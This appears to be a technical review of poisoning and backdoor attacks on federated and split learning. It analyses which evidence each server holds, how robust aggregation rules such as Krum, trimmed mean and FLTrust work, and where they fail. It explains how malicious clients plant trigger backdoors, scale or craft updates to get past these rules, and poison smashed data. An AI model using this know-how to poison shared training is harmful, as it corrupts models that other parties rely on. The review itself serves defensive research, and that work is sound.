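# Poisoning defences in split learning: what is lost when the server sees activations instead of full model updates

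## How federated and split learning work, and what each server receives

Federated learning and split learning both train one neural network on data that several parties hold and do not want to pool. In federated learning, each party, called a client, trains a copy of the whole network on its own data and sends the resulting parameter changes to a server, which combines them. In split learning, each client runs the first few layers of the network, and sometimes the last few as well, while a server runs the rest. Clients mainly send the server the output of their layers, known as smashed data.

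In poisoning, a malicious client manipulates data, labels, smashed data or parameters to damage the trained model. From 2017 on, researchers developed defences for federated learning that compare clients' updates and discard or down-weight those that look wrong. In split learning, the server that runs most of the network does not receive complete updates. The amount of evidence it has instead depends on where the network is cut and who holds the labels.

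Federated learning is already in commercial use. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) lists next-word prediction on Google's Android keyboard, credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank, and a drug-discovery project involving more than ten pharmaceutical companies. The examples for split learning are mostly research studies and proposals. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) cites work on patient records, groups of drones and text classification, and names phones, wearables and small sensors as suitable clients because they cannot train a deep network alone. A newer proposal is to use split learning to fine-tune large language models, which means training an existing model further on specialised text. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), this is attractive because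 a smaller firm could keep its private documents and a few layers on its own machines, and leave the computationally demanding middle layers of a model with billions of parameters to a cloud server.

### One round of federated learning

The server holds a global model, a long list of parameters $w$. It sends $w$ to all clients or to a random selection of them. Client $i$ starts from $w$, trains for one or more steps on its own dataset $D_i$, arrives at new parameters $w_i$, and returns the model update

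$$g_i = w_i - w.$$

The server combines the updates into a single vector $g$ and moves the global model by it, $w \leftarrow w + \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Then the next round begins. The standard way to combine is federated averaging (FedAvg), which weights each client by the size of its dataset:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\, g_i,$$

with $n$ clients and $|D|$ examples in total.

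The server receives the whole effect of each client's training on the model, but no training examples or labels. Every $g_i$ has one entry per parameter, in the same order, so entry 5,000 refers to the same connection in every client's vector. All clients also start training from the same $w$. The defences described below depend on being able to compare these vectors directly.

### Four ways to cut the network

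In **sequential split learning**, the oldest form, the network has two parts. The client runs a batch of examples $x$ through the client part $f_c$ to produce the smashed data $z = f_c(x)$, then sends $z$ and the labels to the server. The server runs the remaining layers $f_s$, computes the loss $L$ by comparing the prediction $f_s(z)$ with the labels, and updates its own layers. It returns only the gradient $\partial L/\partial z$, which measures how the loss changes with the smashed data, and the client uses this gradient to update its own layers. Multiple clients train in turn. When one finishes, it hands its client part to the next, as Liu and colleagues describe, and the server continues with the same server part. The server never has access to the client part.

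**U-shaped split learning** puts a second cut near the end of the network, so the client keeps the first and last layers and the server has only the middle. The client sends smashed data to the server, which sends back its own activations. The client then finishes the prediction and computes the loss against labels that never leave its machine. In the backward pass, the client sends a gradient to the server, which carries it through the middle layers and sends another one back. This doubles the traffic, but Liu and colleagues consider the second cut imperative for fine-tuning language models. The label at each position is the next token of the same text, so a client that uploads its labels also uploads the text. This use of split learning is attracting new interest, and it favours the arrangement in which the server can check least.

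**Split federated learning**, or SplitFed, lets the clients work in parallel and needs two servers. Wan, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *MISA*, set out a round in five steps:

1. The fed server sends the current client part to every client.
2. Each client runs its data through the client part and uploads the smashed data, with labels, to the main server.
3. The main server computes two gradients per client: one for the smashed data, which it returns, and one for the server part. It aggregates the second kind across clients and updates the server part.
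4. Each client updates its client part and uploads the new parameters to the fed server.
5. The fed server aggregates the client parts into the one that opens the next round.

In the fourth step, the fed server receives every client's parameters for the layers below the cut, and it can compare them just as a server in federated learning compares whole models. Descriptions of split learning often say that clients share only activations, but that covers only what the main server receives, and it leaves out the labels. The main server can also compare clients, using the per-client gradients of the server part, which it computes from what the clients send. Each server therefore has only part of the evidence on each client.

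Liu and colleagues distinguish SplitFed V1, the procedure just given, from V2, in which the main server does not aggregate. In V2 the main server processes the clients' smashed data one client at a time, in random order, and updates the server part after each one, so each client's gradient comes from a slightly different server part.

In **feature-split (vertical) learning**, the clients hold different features of the same examples. In the three arrangements above, each client typically has different examples with the same kinds of features, as when several hospitals keep similar records on different patients. Shabbir and colleagues give the case of a bank and an online shop that build a credit-scoring model for customers they share. Each client turns its own columns into smashed data, usually called embeddings in this setting, and the server, which holds the labels, combines the embeddings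 for each customer to make the prediction. Even two honest clients send quite different vectors, because one describes bank accounts and the other purchases.

| Arrangement | Who holds the labels | What the server receives | What the server computes itself | What the server never sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Clients | One complete model update per client | The combined update and the new global model | Inputs and labels |
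| Sequential split learning | Clients, who send them along | Smashed data and labels, one client at a time | Predictions, loss, changes to the server part, the gradient it returns | Inputs and the client part |
| U-shaped split learning | Clients, who keep them | Smashed data, and gradients from the client's last layers | The forward and backward pass through the middle layers | Inputs, labels, predictions, loss, first and last layers |
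| SplitFed, main server | Clients, who send them along | Smashed data and labels from all clients | Predictions, loss, a gradient of the server part for each client | Inputs and client parts |
| SplitFed, fed server | Clients | Each client's updated client part | The aggregate of the client parts | Inputs, labels, smashed data, server part |
| Feature-split learning | Server | One embedding per client for each shared example | Predictions, loss, changes to the server part, a gradient for each client | Raw features and client parts |

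Real systems can combine these rows, because where to cut the network and how to coordinate the clients are separate choices. For example, a designer can add a fed server to a U-shaped network. If one operator runs both SplitFed servers, it has both kinds of evidence, even though the design shows two separate servers.

### What a malicious client can change

An attacker who controls a client has up to four channels. It can change, add or delete training examples. It can falsify labels, most crudely by label flipping, which swaps the labels and leaves the inputs unchanged. It can compute its smashed data correctly and then alter it before sending. It can also alter parameters, which are the model update in federated learning and the client part of the model in SplitFed. The U-shaped arrangement adds another channel, the gradients that the client sends to the server from its last layers. Feature-split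 learning removes the label channel because the clients have no labels.

In federated learning these distinctions matter less to the defender, because whatever a client does reaches the global model through the vector $g_i$, which the server receives. Cao and colleagues point out that any data poisoning attack is also an attack on the update, since training on bad data produces a poisoned update. In split learning, no single message carries all of a client's influence. In SplitFed, a client can send doctored smashed data to the main server, which pushes the server part of the model in a harmful direction, and send an unremarkable client part to the fed server.

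Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack tries to make the model wrong on as many inputs as possible. Its natural measure is the accuracy drop, which is test accuracy without the attack minus test accuracy under it, in percentage points. A backdoor leaves the model working normally except on inputs that carry a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small logo in the corner of a picture. The model assigns those inputs to a class the attacker has also chosen. The measure for a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of trigger-carrying inputs that the model assigns to that class. The accuracy drop doesn't show whether a backdoor is present, since a good backdoor doesn't reduce test accuracy. A malicious client in federated learning can plant a backdoor by adding trigger-carrying examples with the false label to its data and training as usual. Averaging dilutes the result,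 so some attackers multiply the update by a large factor before sending it.

Throughout, the attacker is one or more clients, and the server is honest. A malicious server can use smashed data and gradients to reconstruct private inputs, but that is a separate problem with its own literature.

### Rules that compare complete updates

Plain averaging offers no protection whatever. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious client can force any outcome it likes, not only under averaging but under any fixed weighted sum in which every client counts. The construction takes one line. If the attacker wants the unweighted average of $n$ updates to equal $U$, and knows what the others are sending, it submits

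$$g_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i.$$

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits what outliers can do.

**Krum**, the rule Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps one client's update and discards the rest. Suppose at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. For each update $g_i$, let $\Gamma_i$ be the set of the $n-f-2$ other updates that lie closest to it. The server computes the score

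$$s_i = \sum_{g_j \in \Gamma_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

and uses the update with the lowest score as the global update. The restriction to near neighbours is there for a reason. If the score ran over all the updates, two attackers could cooperate: one sends a vector so far away that it drags the average of the whole group with it, and the other submits exactly that average, which by construction has the smallest total squared distance to everybody. Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$. It also assumes that honest updates are independent estimates of the same true gradient, with a spread that is small compared with the gradient's length.

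**Coordinate-wise trimmed mean** takes the parameters one at a time. For parameter $j$, the server sorts the $n$ values that the clients propose, drops the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, and averages what remains:

$$g^{(j)} = \frac{1}{n-2k} \sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} g^{(j)}_{(i)},$$

where $g^{(j)}_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. The number $k$ has to be at least the number of malicious clients and less than $n/2$. The **coordinate-wise median** goes all the way and takes the middle value for each parameter, or the mean of the middle two when $n$ is even. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), an analysis of both rules, the error bounds contain a term that grows in proportion to the share of malicious clients and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data per client. Recruiting more clients does not shrink that term if the malicious share stays the same.

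*Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a toy example with one parameter in which the median reduces the harm from an attack but does not prevent it. Three honest clients propose −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers propose −4 and −2. The average of all five is −1.14. The median is −0.1, which is far less harmful but still has the wrong sign, even though most of the clients are honest. The attackers can cause this without having their own values selected, because their low proposals shift the median to the lowest honest value.

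**FLTrust**, from Cao and colleagues, gives the server a yardstick of its own. The server collects a small clean dataset, the root dataset, trains on it from the same global model $w$ as everyone else, and obtains a reference update $g_0$. It then gives each client a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the reference, with negative values set to zero:

$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right).$$

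It rescales every update to the length of $g_0$, so that nobody gains influence by sending a large vector, and takes the average weighted by trust:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j} \sum_i TS_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\, g_i.$$

In the toy case, if the reference update were 0.1, FLTrust would give zero weight to both attackers and the honest client at −0.1, and would return 0.1. Cao and colleagues reported a test error of 0.04 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a root dataset of fewer than 100 examples and with 60% of clients colluding in an attack designed against FLTrust. Averaging without an attack gave the same error. The method works as long as the root data do not differ too much from the clients' data.

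All four rules take one complete vector per client, measured from the same starting model. Without that common starting point, a large distance between two updates might only mean that the clients started from different models. Krum, trimmed mean and median use only what the clients send, so they need a majority of clients to be honest (for Krum, somewhat more than a bare majority). FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority because it has a trusted reference update, but to compute that reference the server must be able to run the whole network on its own examples.

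### What full updates can buy

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in ordinary federated learning. Four clients, representing four operators, trained a small network of 30,018 parameters on NASA's simulated records of turbofan engines running to failure. The network estimates how many flight cycles an engine has left and flags engines close to failure. Each client held records for 50 engines, and one client was malicious. In 30% of its training samples, the malicious client set one temperature sensor to an unusually low value at the last reading and relabelled the engine as healthy. It then trained normally on the altered data, aiming to produce a model that reports "not faulty" for a failing engine whenever this trigger appears.

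Over five runs, the backdoor worked on an average of 94.9% of failing engines with plain averaging, 49.8% with trimmed mean or median, and 6.4% with Krum. The server inspected no data, and these rates differed only because of how it combined the same four vectors. Ordinary testing would have missed the attack, because the error on clean data under averaging was 16.86 cycles with the backdoor and 16.59 without it. When nobody attacked, Krum was less accurate than averaging, with an error of 18.65 cycles, as expected of a rule that discards the work of three of the four clients in every round.

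Four clients is a very small federation, and it distorts the comparison. Trimmed mean and median have the same figure because, with four values, both average the middle two. Krum's guarantee against one attacker requires at least five clients, so the theorem does not cover its success here. With six clients, the order stayed the same but the gaps narrowed: 45.8% for averaging, 18.2% for trimmed mean, 11.6% for median and 3.4% for Krum. On a harder version of the engine data with four clients, trimmed mean and median hardly helped (92.6%, against 99.9% for averaging), while Krum reduced the figure to 16.1%. The trigger was also fixed in advance. Mitra and colleagues warn that an attacker who kept the malicious update close to the honest ones would probably get past Krum.

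These rules can fail even when the server receives full updates. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, crafted updates that raised the error of a Krum-trained digit classifier from 0.11 to 0.75. Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, observe that when clients' data differ a great deal (non-IID data), honest updates also lie far apart, so removing outliers may work poorly. Wan and colleagues have since recorded large accuracy drops in SplitFed with Krum, trimmed mean and median in place, but attributing a failure there to the missing half of the model requires a comparison with the same rule applied to full updates.

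## What a defence loses when the model is cut

*HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025) attributes the weakness of older defences in SplitFed to "limited access to complete model updates". The paper compares its own defence with ten others, but only within SplitFed, so it never tests the same rule on both full and partial updates. The explanation may still be right. Much of it can be checked by working out which part of the update is missing, which server lacks it, and what a rule such as Krum computes from the rest.

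### The factor the server does not have

Write $\theta_c$ for the parameters of the client part and $\theta_s$ for those of the server part. In federated learning with one training step per round, a client's update is the gradient of its loss with respect to all these parameters, multiplied by the learning rate and with the sign reversed. Cutting the network cuts that gradient in two. For the client's piece, the chain rule gives

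$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_c} = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_c}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}.$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial z$ is the gradient that the server returns to the client. $\partial z/\partial \theta_c$ is how the smashed data change with the client's parameters, and computing it requires the input $x$ and the current $\theta_c$. In sequential split learning the server has neither $x$ nor $\theta_c$, so it can't work out what the client's update should be or check an update the client claims to have made. Shabbir and colleagues remark that split learning lacks robust ways to verify the integrity of training, and the server's inability to compute $\partial z/\partial \theta_c$ is one reason.

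The main server can still compute the gradient of its own part, $\partial L/\partial \theta_s$, because this depends only on the smashed data, the labels and the server part, all of which it has. If it keeps the clients separate, a defence has a vector for every client, covering every parameter above the cut. This is the case in SplitFed V1, which Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues introduced in *SplitFed* (2020). *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (2023) describes the arrangement as one copy of the server part per client. SplitFed V2 processes clients one at a time, as does the method in *Federated Split Learning with Improved Communication and Storage Efficiency* (2025). This still yields a vector per client, though not from a common starting point. A server that mixed several clients' samples in one batch and kept only the total gradient would have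 no per-client vectors.

In U-shaped split learning, the server calculates even its own part of the model update from a gradient that the client sends. It can calculate this part correctly and still get a poisoned result, and it has no label or loss to check the result against.

Split learning creates this gap deliberately, to protect clients' privacy. Thapa and colleagues see a privacy advantage in the main server never receiving the client-part updates and the fed server never receiving the server part. To recover private inputs, the main server would first have to infer the client part's parameters, which they consider highly unlikely when the client's layers are large enough and a more serious possibility when the client part is small. In *ZORRO*, Sheybani, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025) require that any defence in the U-shaped arrangement let clients keep both their first and last layers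 from the server. A defender who asked for the missing half would be asking clients to give up this protection.

### Five clients, one of them malicious

An invented example with two parameters shows what the cut does to Krum. The client computes $z = ax$ from a single number $x$, the server predicts $bz$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(bz - y)^2$. Both parameters currently equal 1. Four honest clients hold $x = 0.9$, $1.0$, $1.0$ and $1.1$, each with the label $y = 2x$. Predictions are half of what they should be, so $a$ and $b$ both need to grow, and the gradients agree:

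$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (bz-y)\,b\,x = -x^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (bz-y)\,z = -x^2.$$

The fifth client is malicious. It sends the server the ordinary values $z = 1$ and $y = 2$ but reports a gradient of $+5$ for the client part. With five clients and at most one attacker, Krum scores each client by the sum of the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours.

| Client | Client-part gradient | Server-part gradient | Krum score on both | Krum score on server part only |
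|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, $x = 0.9$ | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Honest, $x = 1.0$ | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Honest, $x = 1.0$ | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Honest, $x = 1.1$ | −1.21 | −1.21 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Malicious | +5.00 | −1.00 | 69.8 | 0 |

On full vectors, the malicious client's score is nearly a thousand times that of a typical honest one. On the server part alone, the malicious client scores 0 and ties for best with two honest clients. Blanchard and colleagues settle ties in favour of the smallest identifier, so whether Krum selects the attacker depends on the clients' numbering. The choice makes no difference to the server part, because all three tied clients have the same gradient there. The attack damages $a$, because a plain average of the five client-part gradients is about $+0.2$, whereas the honest average is about $-1$, so $a$ shrinks when it should grow.

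The main server could not have ruled out the $+5$ from what it received. It has $z = 1$ and $\partial L/\partial z = -1$, so an honest client-part gradient equals $-x$. But a client with $x = -5$ and $a = -0.2$ would also send $z = 1$, and its honest gradient would be $+5$. Without $x$ or $a$, the server cannot tell the two clients apart.

Where the $+5$ goes depends on the arrangement. In SplitFed it goes to the fed server, either as a gradient or as the resulting client part, and Krum run there on the client-part gradients alone again gives the attacker a score of 69.8. In sequential split learning it goes only to the next client. With a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker hands over $a = 0.5$ instead of the honest $a = 1.1$, while the server part moves to $b = 1.1$ in either case. If the next client is honest and has $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, its loss is now 1.05 instead of 0.31. This gives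 the server its first sign of the attack, but the sign appears in an honest client's messages.

The fifth client can instead poison the label by sending $z = 1$ with $y = -2$. The prediction is 1, the error is 3, and the server-part gradient is $+3$, opposite in direction to the other clients' gradients. Krum on the server part alone gives this client a score of 30.5, compared with 0.04 for the two clients in the middle. The main server can also check the loss directly, which is 4.5 for this client and between 0.4 and 0.6 for the others.

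So the cut hides some poisoning from the main server, but not all of it. Manipulated smashed data and labels pass through the server part and can change its gradient, although a careful attacker can keep the change small. If a client sends normal smashed data and then alters only its own layers, the main server's calculations for that step don't change. This is an inference from the chain rule and applies only to the main server.

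### Running the old rules on activations

A server that cannot see complete updates can apply the same rules to the smashed data instead. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a trimmed mean that removes the extreme values in each dimension of the embeddings before averaging, and reports that such adaptations offer limited robustness. The formulas still apply because smashed data are also vectors, but the distances are now between activations rather than model updates.

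If the fifth client in the example is instead honest, with $x = -1$ and $y = -2$, it sends $z = -1$ while the others send values around 1. Both of its gradients equal $-x^2 = -1$, the same as for the two clients in the middle, so Krum on full updates scores it 0. Krum on the smashed data scores it 7.6, against 0.01 for the clients in the middle, and ranks this useful client last by a wide margin. The client with the false label sends $z = 1$ and scores 0 on the smashed data, the best possible score. Clients can therefore send very different activations that imply the same change to the model, or identical activations that imply opposite changes.

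In a real network, activations vary with the content of each example, and they are supposed to. A hospital that treats a rare disease sends smashed data unlike anyone else's, and to a rule that looks for outliers it resembles an attacker. Krum's guarantee rests on honest vectors being independent estimates of one true gradient. The honest activations of a cat and a lorry are not estimates of any common quantity, so the theorem has nothing to say about them. (This too is an inference, from the theorem's assumptions.)

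Comparing each example only with others of its class removes part of the problem. Xie, Huang and Lyu (2026), in *TOFD*, a SplitFed defence, do this, and they object to the common practice of using one threshold for all classes, because some classes are naturally more spread out than others. Their method has the following steps:

1. For each class, the server measures how far each client's smashed data lie from a running record of clean data for that class, and marks unusually distant clients as suspects.
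2. It measures how much the class's overall distribution shifts when it removes one trusted client at a time. The largest such shift becomes the margin for that class.
3. It adds each suspect to the trusted group in turn. A suspect that shifts the distribution by no more than the margin is cleared as merely different.
4. For the clients that remain under suspicion, it checks individual samples in that class against a threshold, which is looser for classes with a wider margin.

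Xie and colleagues tested parts of their method on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, who poisoned both their data and their smashed data. When client datasets differed, the full method reached 81.8% accuracy, and replacing the class-specific margin with a global average lowered this to 74.5%. With uniform data the drop was smaller, from 85.8% to 80.5%. The difference fits the account in which the filter mistakes honest variety for an attack, though accuracy alone doesn't show which samples the filter got wrong. Xie and colleagues also found that some poisoned samples got past the filter when attackers kept their shift inside the margin.

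The server can sort activations by class only if it receives their labels. Sorting helps the defender because an activation with a false label may look out of place among the other examples in that class. In U-shaped split learning the server has no labels, so it would have to compare all the activations with one another.

The old rules also end by producing an update, which is an average, a median, or one chosen vector. No such step exists for activations. Take two honest examples from the toy network, $x = 1$ with $y = 2$ and $x = -1$ with $y = -2$. Each gives a server-part gradient of $-1$, so both would increase $b$ by the same amount. Averaging their activations and labels instead gives $z = 0$ with $y = 0$, whose gradient is 0, so $b$ would not change. Averaging would not help the clients either, because each needs the gradient for the smashed data it sent in order to train its own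 layers.

A filter on activations therefore has to keep or drop what it receives, and dropping does harm that averaging away an outlier does not. When Xie and colleagues discarded every client their method had identified as malicious, instead of only the suspicious samples, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 71.5% with differing datasets and from 85.8% to 77.2% with uniform ones. This was the largest loss from removing any component of the method. Dou and colleagues point out that a majority rule that keeps only the half of the embeddings nearest the median may also exclude a large share of the benign ones. If 5% of the embeddings are poisoned, the clean embeddings it discards make up at least 45% of the total, even when it catches every poisoned one.

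Even if the main server filters perfectly, client parts trained under an attacker's control can carry malicious patterns into the global model when the fed server aggregates them, as Xie and colleagues note. They add a term to the server's loss to counter this. Without that term, accuracy dropped by 1.4 points with uniform data and 1.8 points with differing data. The attackers in that test did not tamper with their parameters directly, so these figures give little indication of how much damage a deliberately altered client part could do.

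### When every client has its own representation

In SplitFed, every client starts the round with the same client-side model, so the 17th value in the smashed data means roughly the same thing for all of them, even though their examples differ. In feature-split learning, each client has its own network for its own columns, so the 17th value from a bank has no relation to the 17th value from an online shop.

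Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *VFLIP*, call embeddings computed from different feature subsets "difficult to compare", unlike the updates in federated learning. If the bank reversed the sign of every number in its embeddings and the server reversed the corresponding weights in its first layer, all predictions would stay the same, but the distance between the bank's embedding and the shop's could change a lot. That makes the distance a poor test for malice. This is an inference from how such networks work, and it concerns distances between clients, not between one client's embeddings for different customers.

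Cho and colleagues avoid the problem by checking each client's embedding against predictions made from the other clients' embeddings. After training, they fit an additional network to reconstruct one client's embedding from another's. When a new example arrives, the server uses each client's embedding to predict each of the others and measures the error. If the predictions from more than half the clients miss an embedding by more than a threshold, the server treats that embedding as malicious and replaces it with a reconstruction from the rest. Across five datasets, this cut the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57%. The defence acts when the model is in use, so it doesn't keep the backdoor out during training, and it assumes that fewer than half of the clients are attackers.

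Dou and colleagues instead have the server combine the clients' embeddings for each example and then compare the combined vectors across examples. They call their setting split learning, but it is the feature-split arrangement. The combined vectors share a representation, but an outlier identifies an example rather than a client, and the comparison again includes the variation between honest examples.

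A defender with no natural basis for comparing clients tends to need a reference from outside. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) reviews the defences built for this arrangement and concludes that all of them rely, explicitly or implicitly, on clean reference embeddings, which it considers unlikely to be available in practice.

### What "limited access" runs together

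The phrase from *HealSplit* covers several distinct problems, which other papers also group together. Sheybani and colleagues, for example, list partial observability and non-comparable models as a single challenge. Each cause would need a different remedy, so this section treats them separately. The separation is inferred from the designs and the rules, and none of the experiments described so far isolates a single cause.

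In sequential and U-shaped split learning, no server receives the update to the client's part of the model. Better statistics on the server can't recover that update, because the client can send the same messages whether its update is honest or malicious, as in the $+5$ example. The defender can wait for effects to show up in later steps, or get the client to reveal or prove something about its layers.

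SplitFed divides the update between two servers, with one piece on the fed server and the other on the main server. How much this weakens a defence depends on its aggregation rule. Trimmed mean and median treat each parameter separately, so running them on the two pieces gives exactly the same result as running them on the whole vector. If they do worse in SplitFed than in federated learning, the cause must be a difference in the attacks or the training rather than the division itself, provided both servers apply the rule to separate gradients from the same starting model. Wan and colleagues, for example, built an attack that works on both halves at once.

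Krum is different, because it scores whole vectors. Two servers running it independently may pick different clients and join one client's lower layers to a server part trained on another's data. Yet squared distances add up across the cut:

$$\lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2 = \lVert g_i^{c} - g_j^{c} \rVert^2 + \lVert g_i^{s} - g_j^{s} \rVert^2,$$

where $c$ and $s$ mark the client and server pieces. If the servers exchanged their tables of pairwise distances, they could compute the full Krum score without exchanging any parameters. FLTrust needs more cooperation. The main server can't turn its clean examples into smashed data without the client part, and the fed server has the client part but can't compute a loss. A trusted client that held the clean examples and took part in training would supply both pieces of the reference update.

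Any such exchange weakens the separation that SplitFed depends on. *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023) states that protecting clients' data requires a trustworthy fed server that does not collude with the main server. Combining the two servers doesn't necessarily help the defender either. Thapa and colleagues suggest that the main server could do the fed server's work if it aggregated the client parts in encrypted form, but it would then hold both parts of the model and still be unable to read the clients' part.

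A defence that uses smashed data compares examples, whereas the old rules compared updates. It would still do so if the servers pooled their evidence. In feature-split learning, comparison is harder still because the clients' vectors have no common coordinates. However, smashed data arrive one example at a time, before the server has trained on them, while a federated update blends all of a client's examples into one vector. Xie and colleagues therefore argue that the main server is a good place to intercept poison early.

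## Trimmed mean and median in split federated learning: a claim of greater robustness and its rebuttal

Xie and Lyu's *HealSplit* does not compare the same rule in federated learning and SplitFed, but an earlier study did. In *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) defended both arrangements with trimmed mean and median and attacked both by the same method. The results favoured SplitFed, which lost no more accuracy than federated learning in any setting. A year later, Wan and colleagues replied with MISA, an attack that poisons both halves of the network. Later experiments cover more attacks and many more defences, but most omit the federated baseline that makes the 2022 study useful here.

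### Fewer parameters for the attacker

Khan and colleagues begin with an argument about size. Large models are easier to poison discreetly, because changes too small to notice in any one parameter add up over millions of them. As a simplified illustration, suppose a robust rule lets the attacker shift each of $d$ parameters by at most $\varepsilon$. The whole model can then move by up to

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{d},$$

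so an attacker with a hundredth of the parameters can move the model a tenth as far. A SplitFed client submits only its client part to the fed server. Khan and colleagues therefore predicted that attacks on robust aggregation would do less harm there than in federated learning.

They tested this with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The main task was CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, divided among the clients as IID data. They trained two older image-recognition networks, AlexNet and VGG11, first in federated learning and then in SplitFed, where they cut AlexNet at its first, second or third max-pooling layer and VGG11 at its second, third or fourth. A max-pooling layer shrinks the image between groups of ordinary layers, and a later cut gives the client more of the network. The second task was FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits in 62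 classes, sorted by writer so that client datasets differ. They used a small four-layer network for this task and drew 100 of the 3,550 writers at random in each round.

The attackers knew the honest clients' updates and the aggregation rule, and they pushed their own updates as far from the honest average as that rule allowed. Khan and colleagues present this as an upper bound on what such an attack can achieve. The defender also had some advantage, because trimmed mean discarded exactly as many values at each end as there were attackers. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, it averaged the middle 60 values.

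In SplitFed, all of this took place at the fed server. The attackers did not tamper with smashed data, and the study left out the variant in which the main server aggregates as well. The accuracy drops, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Network and rule | Federated learning | SplitFed, early cut | SplitFed, middle cut | SplitFed, late cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trimmed mean | 49.3 | 9.05 | 29.39 | 41.42 |
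| AlexNet, median | 29.19 | 7.42 | 26.34 | 29.1 |
| VGG11, trimmed mean | 47 | 14.68 | 40.93 | 46 |
| VGG11, median | 39.5 | 6.81 | 36.92 | 39.5 |
| FEMNIST network, trimmed mean | 18 | 0 | 2.3 | 8 |
| FEMNIST network, median | 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

Khan and colleagues attribute the range from 9.05 to 41.42 to AlexNet in their text, but the same sentence calls the two cuts "VGG v1" and "VGG v3". According to their results table, the range is for AlexNet, and the range for VGG11 under the same rule is 14.68 to 46.

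AlexNet's accuracy in federated learning with trimmed mean fell from 62.4% to about 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. With the early cut, it still reached 54%.

### How the cut position changes the "five times" claim

Khan and colleagues state in their abstract that poisoning reduces accuracy five times less in SplitFed than in federated learning, but the abstract does not mention the cut. The figure roughly fits two of the four early-cut results on CIFAR-10 (5.4 times for AlexNet with trimmed mean and 5.8 times for VGG11 with the median). The other two ratios are 3.2 and 3.9. At the late cut, the ratio is 1.2 for AlexNet with trimmed mean, and the other three results show almost no advantage.

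For VGG11, the late cut leaves a less accurate model after the attack than federated learning does. With trimmed mean, the SplitFed model fell 46 points, from 67% to 21%, while the federated one fell 47 points, from 73% to 26%. Khan and colleagues compared drops because accuracy without an attack varies with the network and the cut. That is a reasonable way to isolate the attack's effect, but somebody who has to use the model will care about its accuracy after the attack.

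The number of parameters doesn't explain the pattern very well either. In a standard VGG11 with one fully connected layer at the end, the client holds about 0.8% of the weights at the early cut, 10% at the middle cut and 49% at the late one. These shares are counted from the standard layer sizes, not taken from the study. The drop under trimmed mean at those three positions was 31%, 87% and 98% of the drop in federated learning. These percentages are much higher than the client's shares of the weights, and also higher than the square roots of those shares, which are 9%, 32% and 70%.

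Accuracy need not fall in proportion to how far the parameters move, so this doesn't refute the argument about size. But the position of the poisoned layers probably matters too. The first layers feed all the others, and the server's layers can keep training and partly adapt to a damaged client part, but a late cut leaves few layers to adapt. No experiment in the study separates the effect of size from that of position, for example by giving the attacker the same number of parameters at different depths.

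SplitFed was also less sensitive to the number of attackers. For AlexNet with trimmed mean, raising the malicious share from 10% to 15% added 11 points to the accuracy drop in federated learning and 4 points in SplitFed. But at the middle cut, with 30% of clients malicious, AlexNet's accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

The FEMNIST results need more caution. In the first attempt, which used the CIFAR-10 learning rate and poisoned every round, accuracy ended below 10%. Khan and colleagues attribute this to honest updates varying so much that attackers had plenty of room to craft malicious ones. They then cut the learning rate to a tenth and began the attack only after several clean rounds. The small drops in the table come from this gentler test, so they are poor evidence that uneven data protect a model. However, Khan and colleagues say in their introduction that the attacks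 were stronger on IID data.

They advise cutting the network early, which also suits weak devices but carries the privacy risk that Thapa and colleagues saw when the client holds only a small part of the model.

The study is a counterexample to the simplest explanation of why old defences fail, which is that the server sees too little of each client's update. The fed server saw only part of each update, yet trimmed mean and median did at least as well as they had with the whole update. However, the comparison changes both how much of the update the rule receives and how much the attacker can alter. Since both rules treat each parameter separately, Khan and colleagues mostly measured the effect of giving the attacker fewer parameters to alter, and their attackers did not tamper with the other channel.

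### MISA: poisoning both halves

Khan and colleagues had noticed that channel and suggested perturbing the smashed data as a topic for future work. By the time Wan and colleagues took up that topic, the claim no longer included the condition about the cut. In their abstract, they refer to a fivefold improvement over federated learning and a "conventional belief" that SplitFed resists poisoning.

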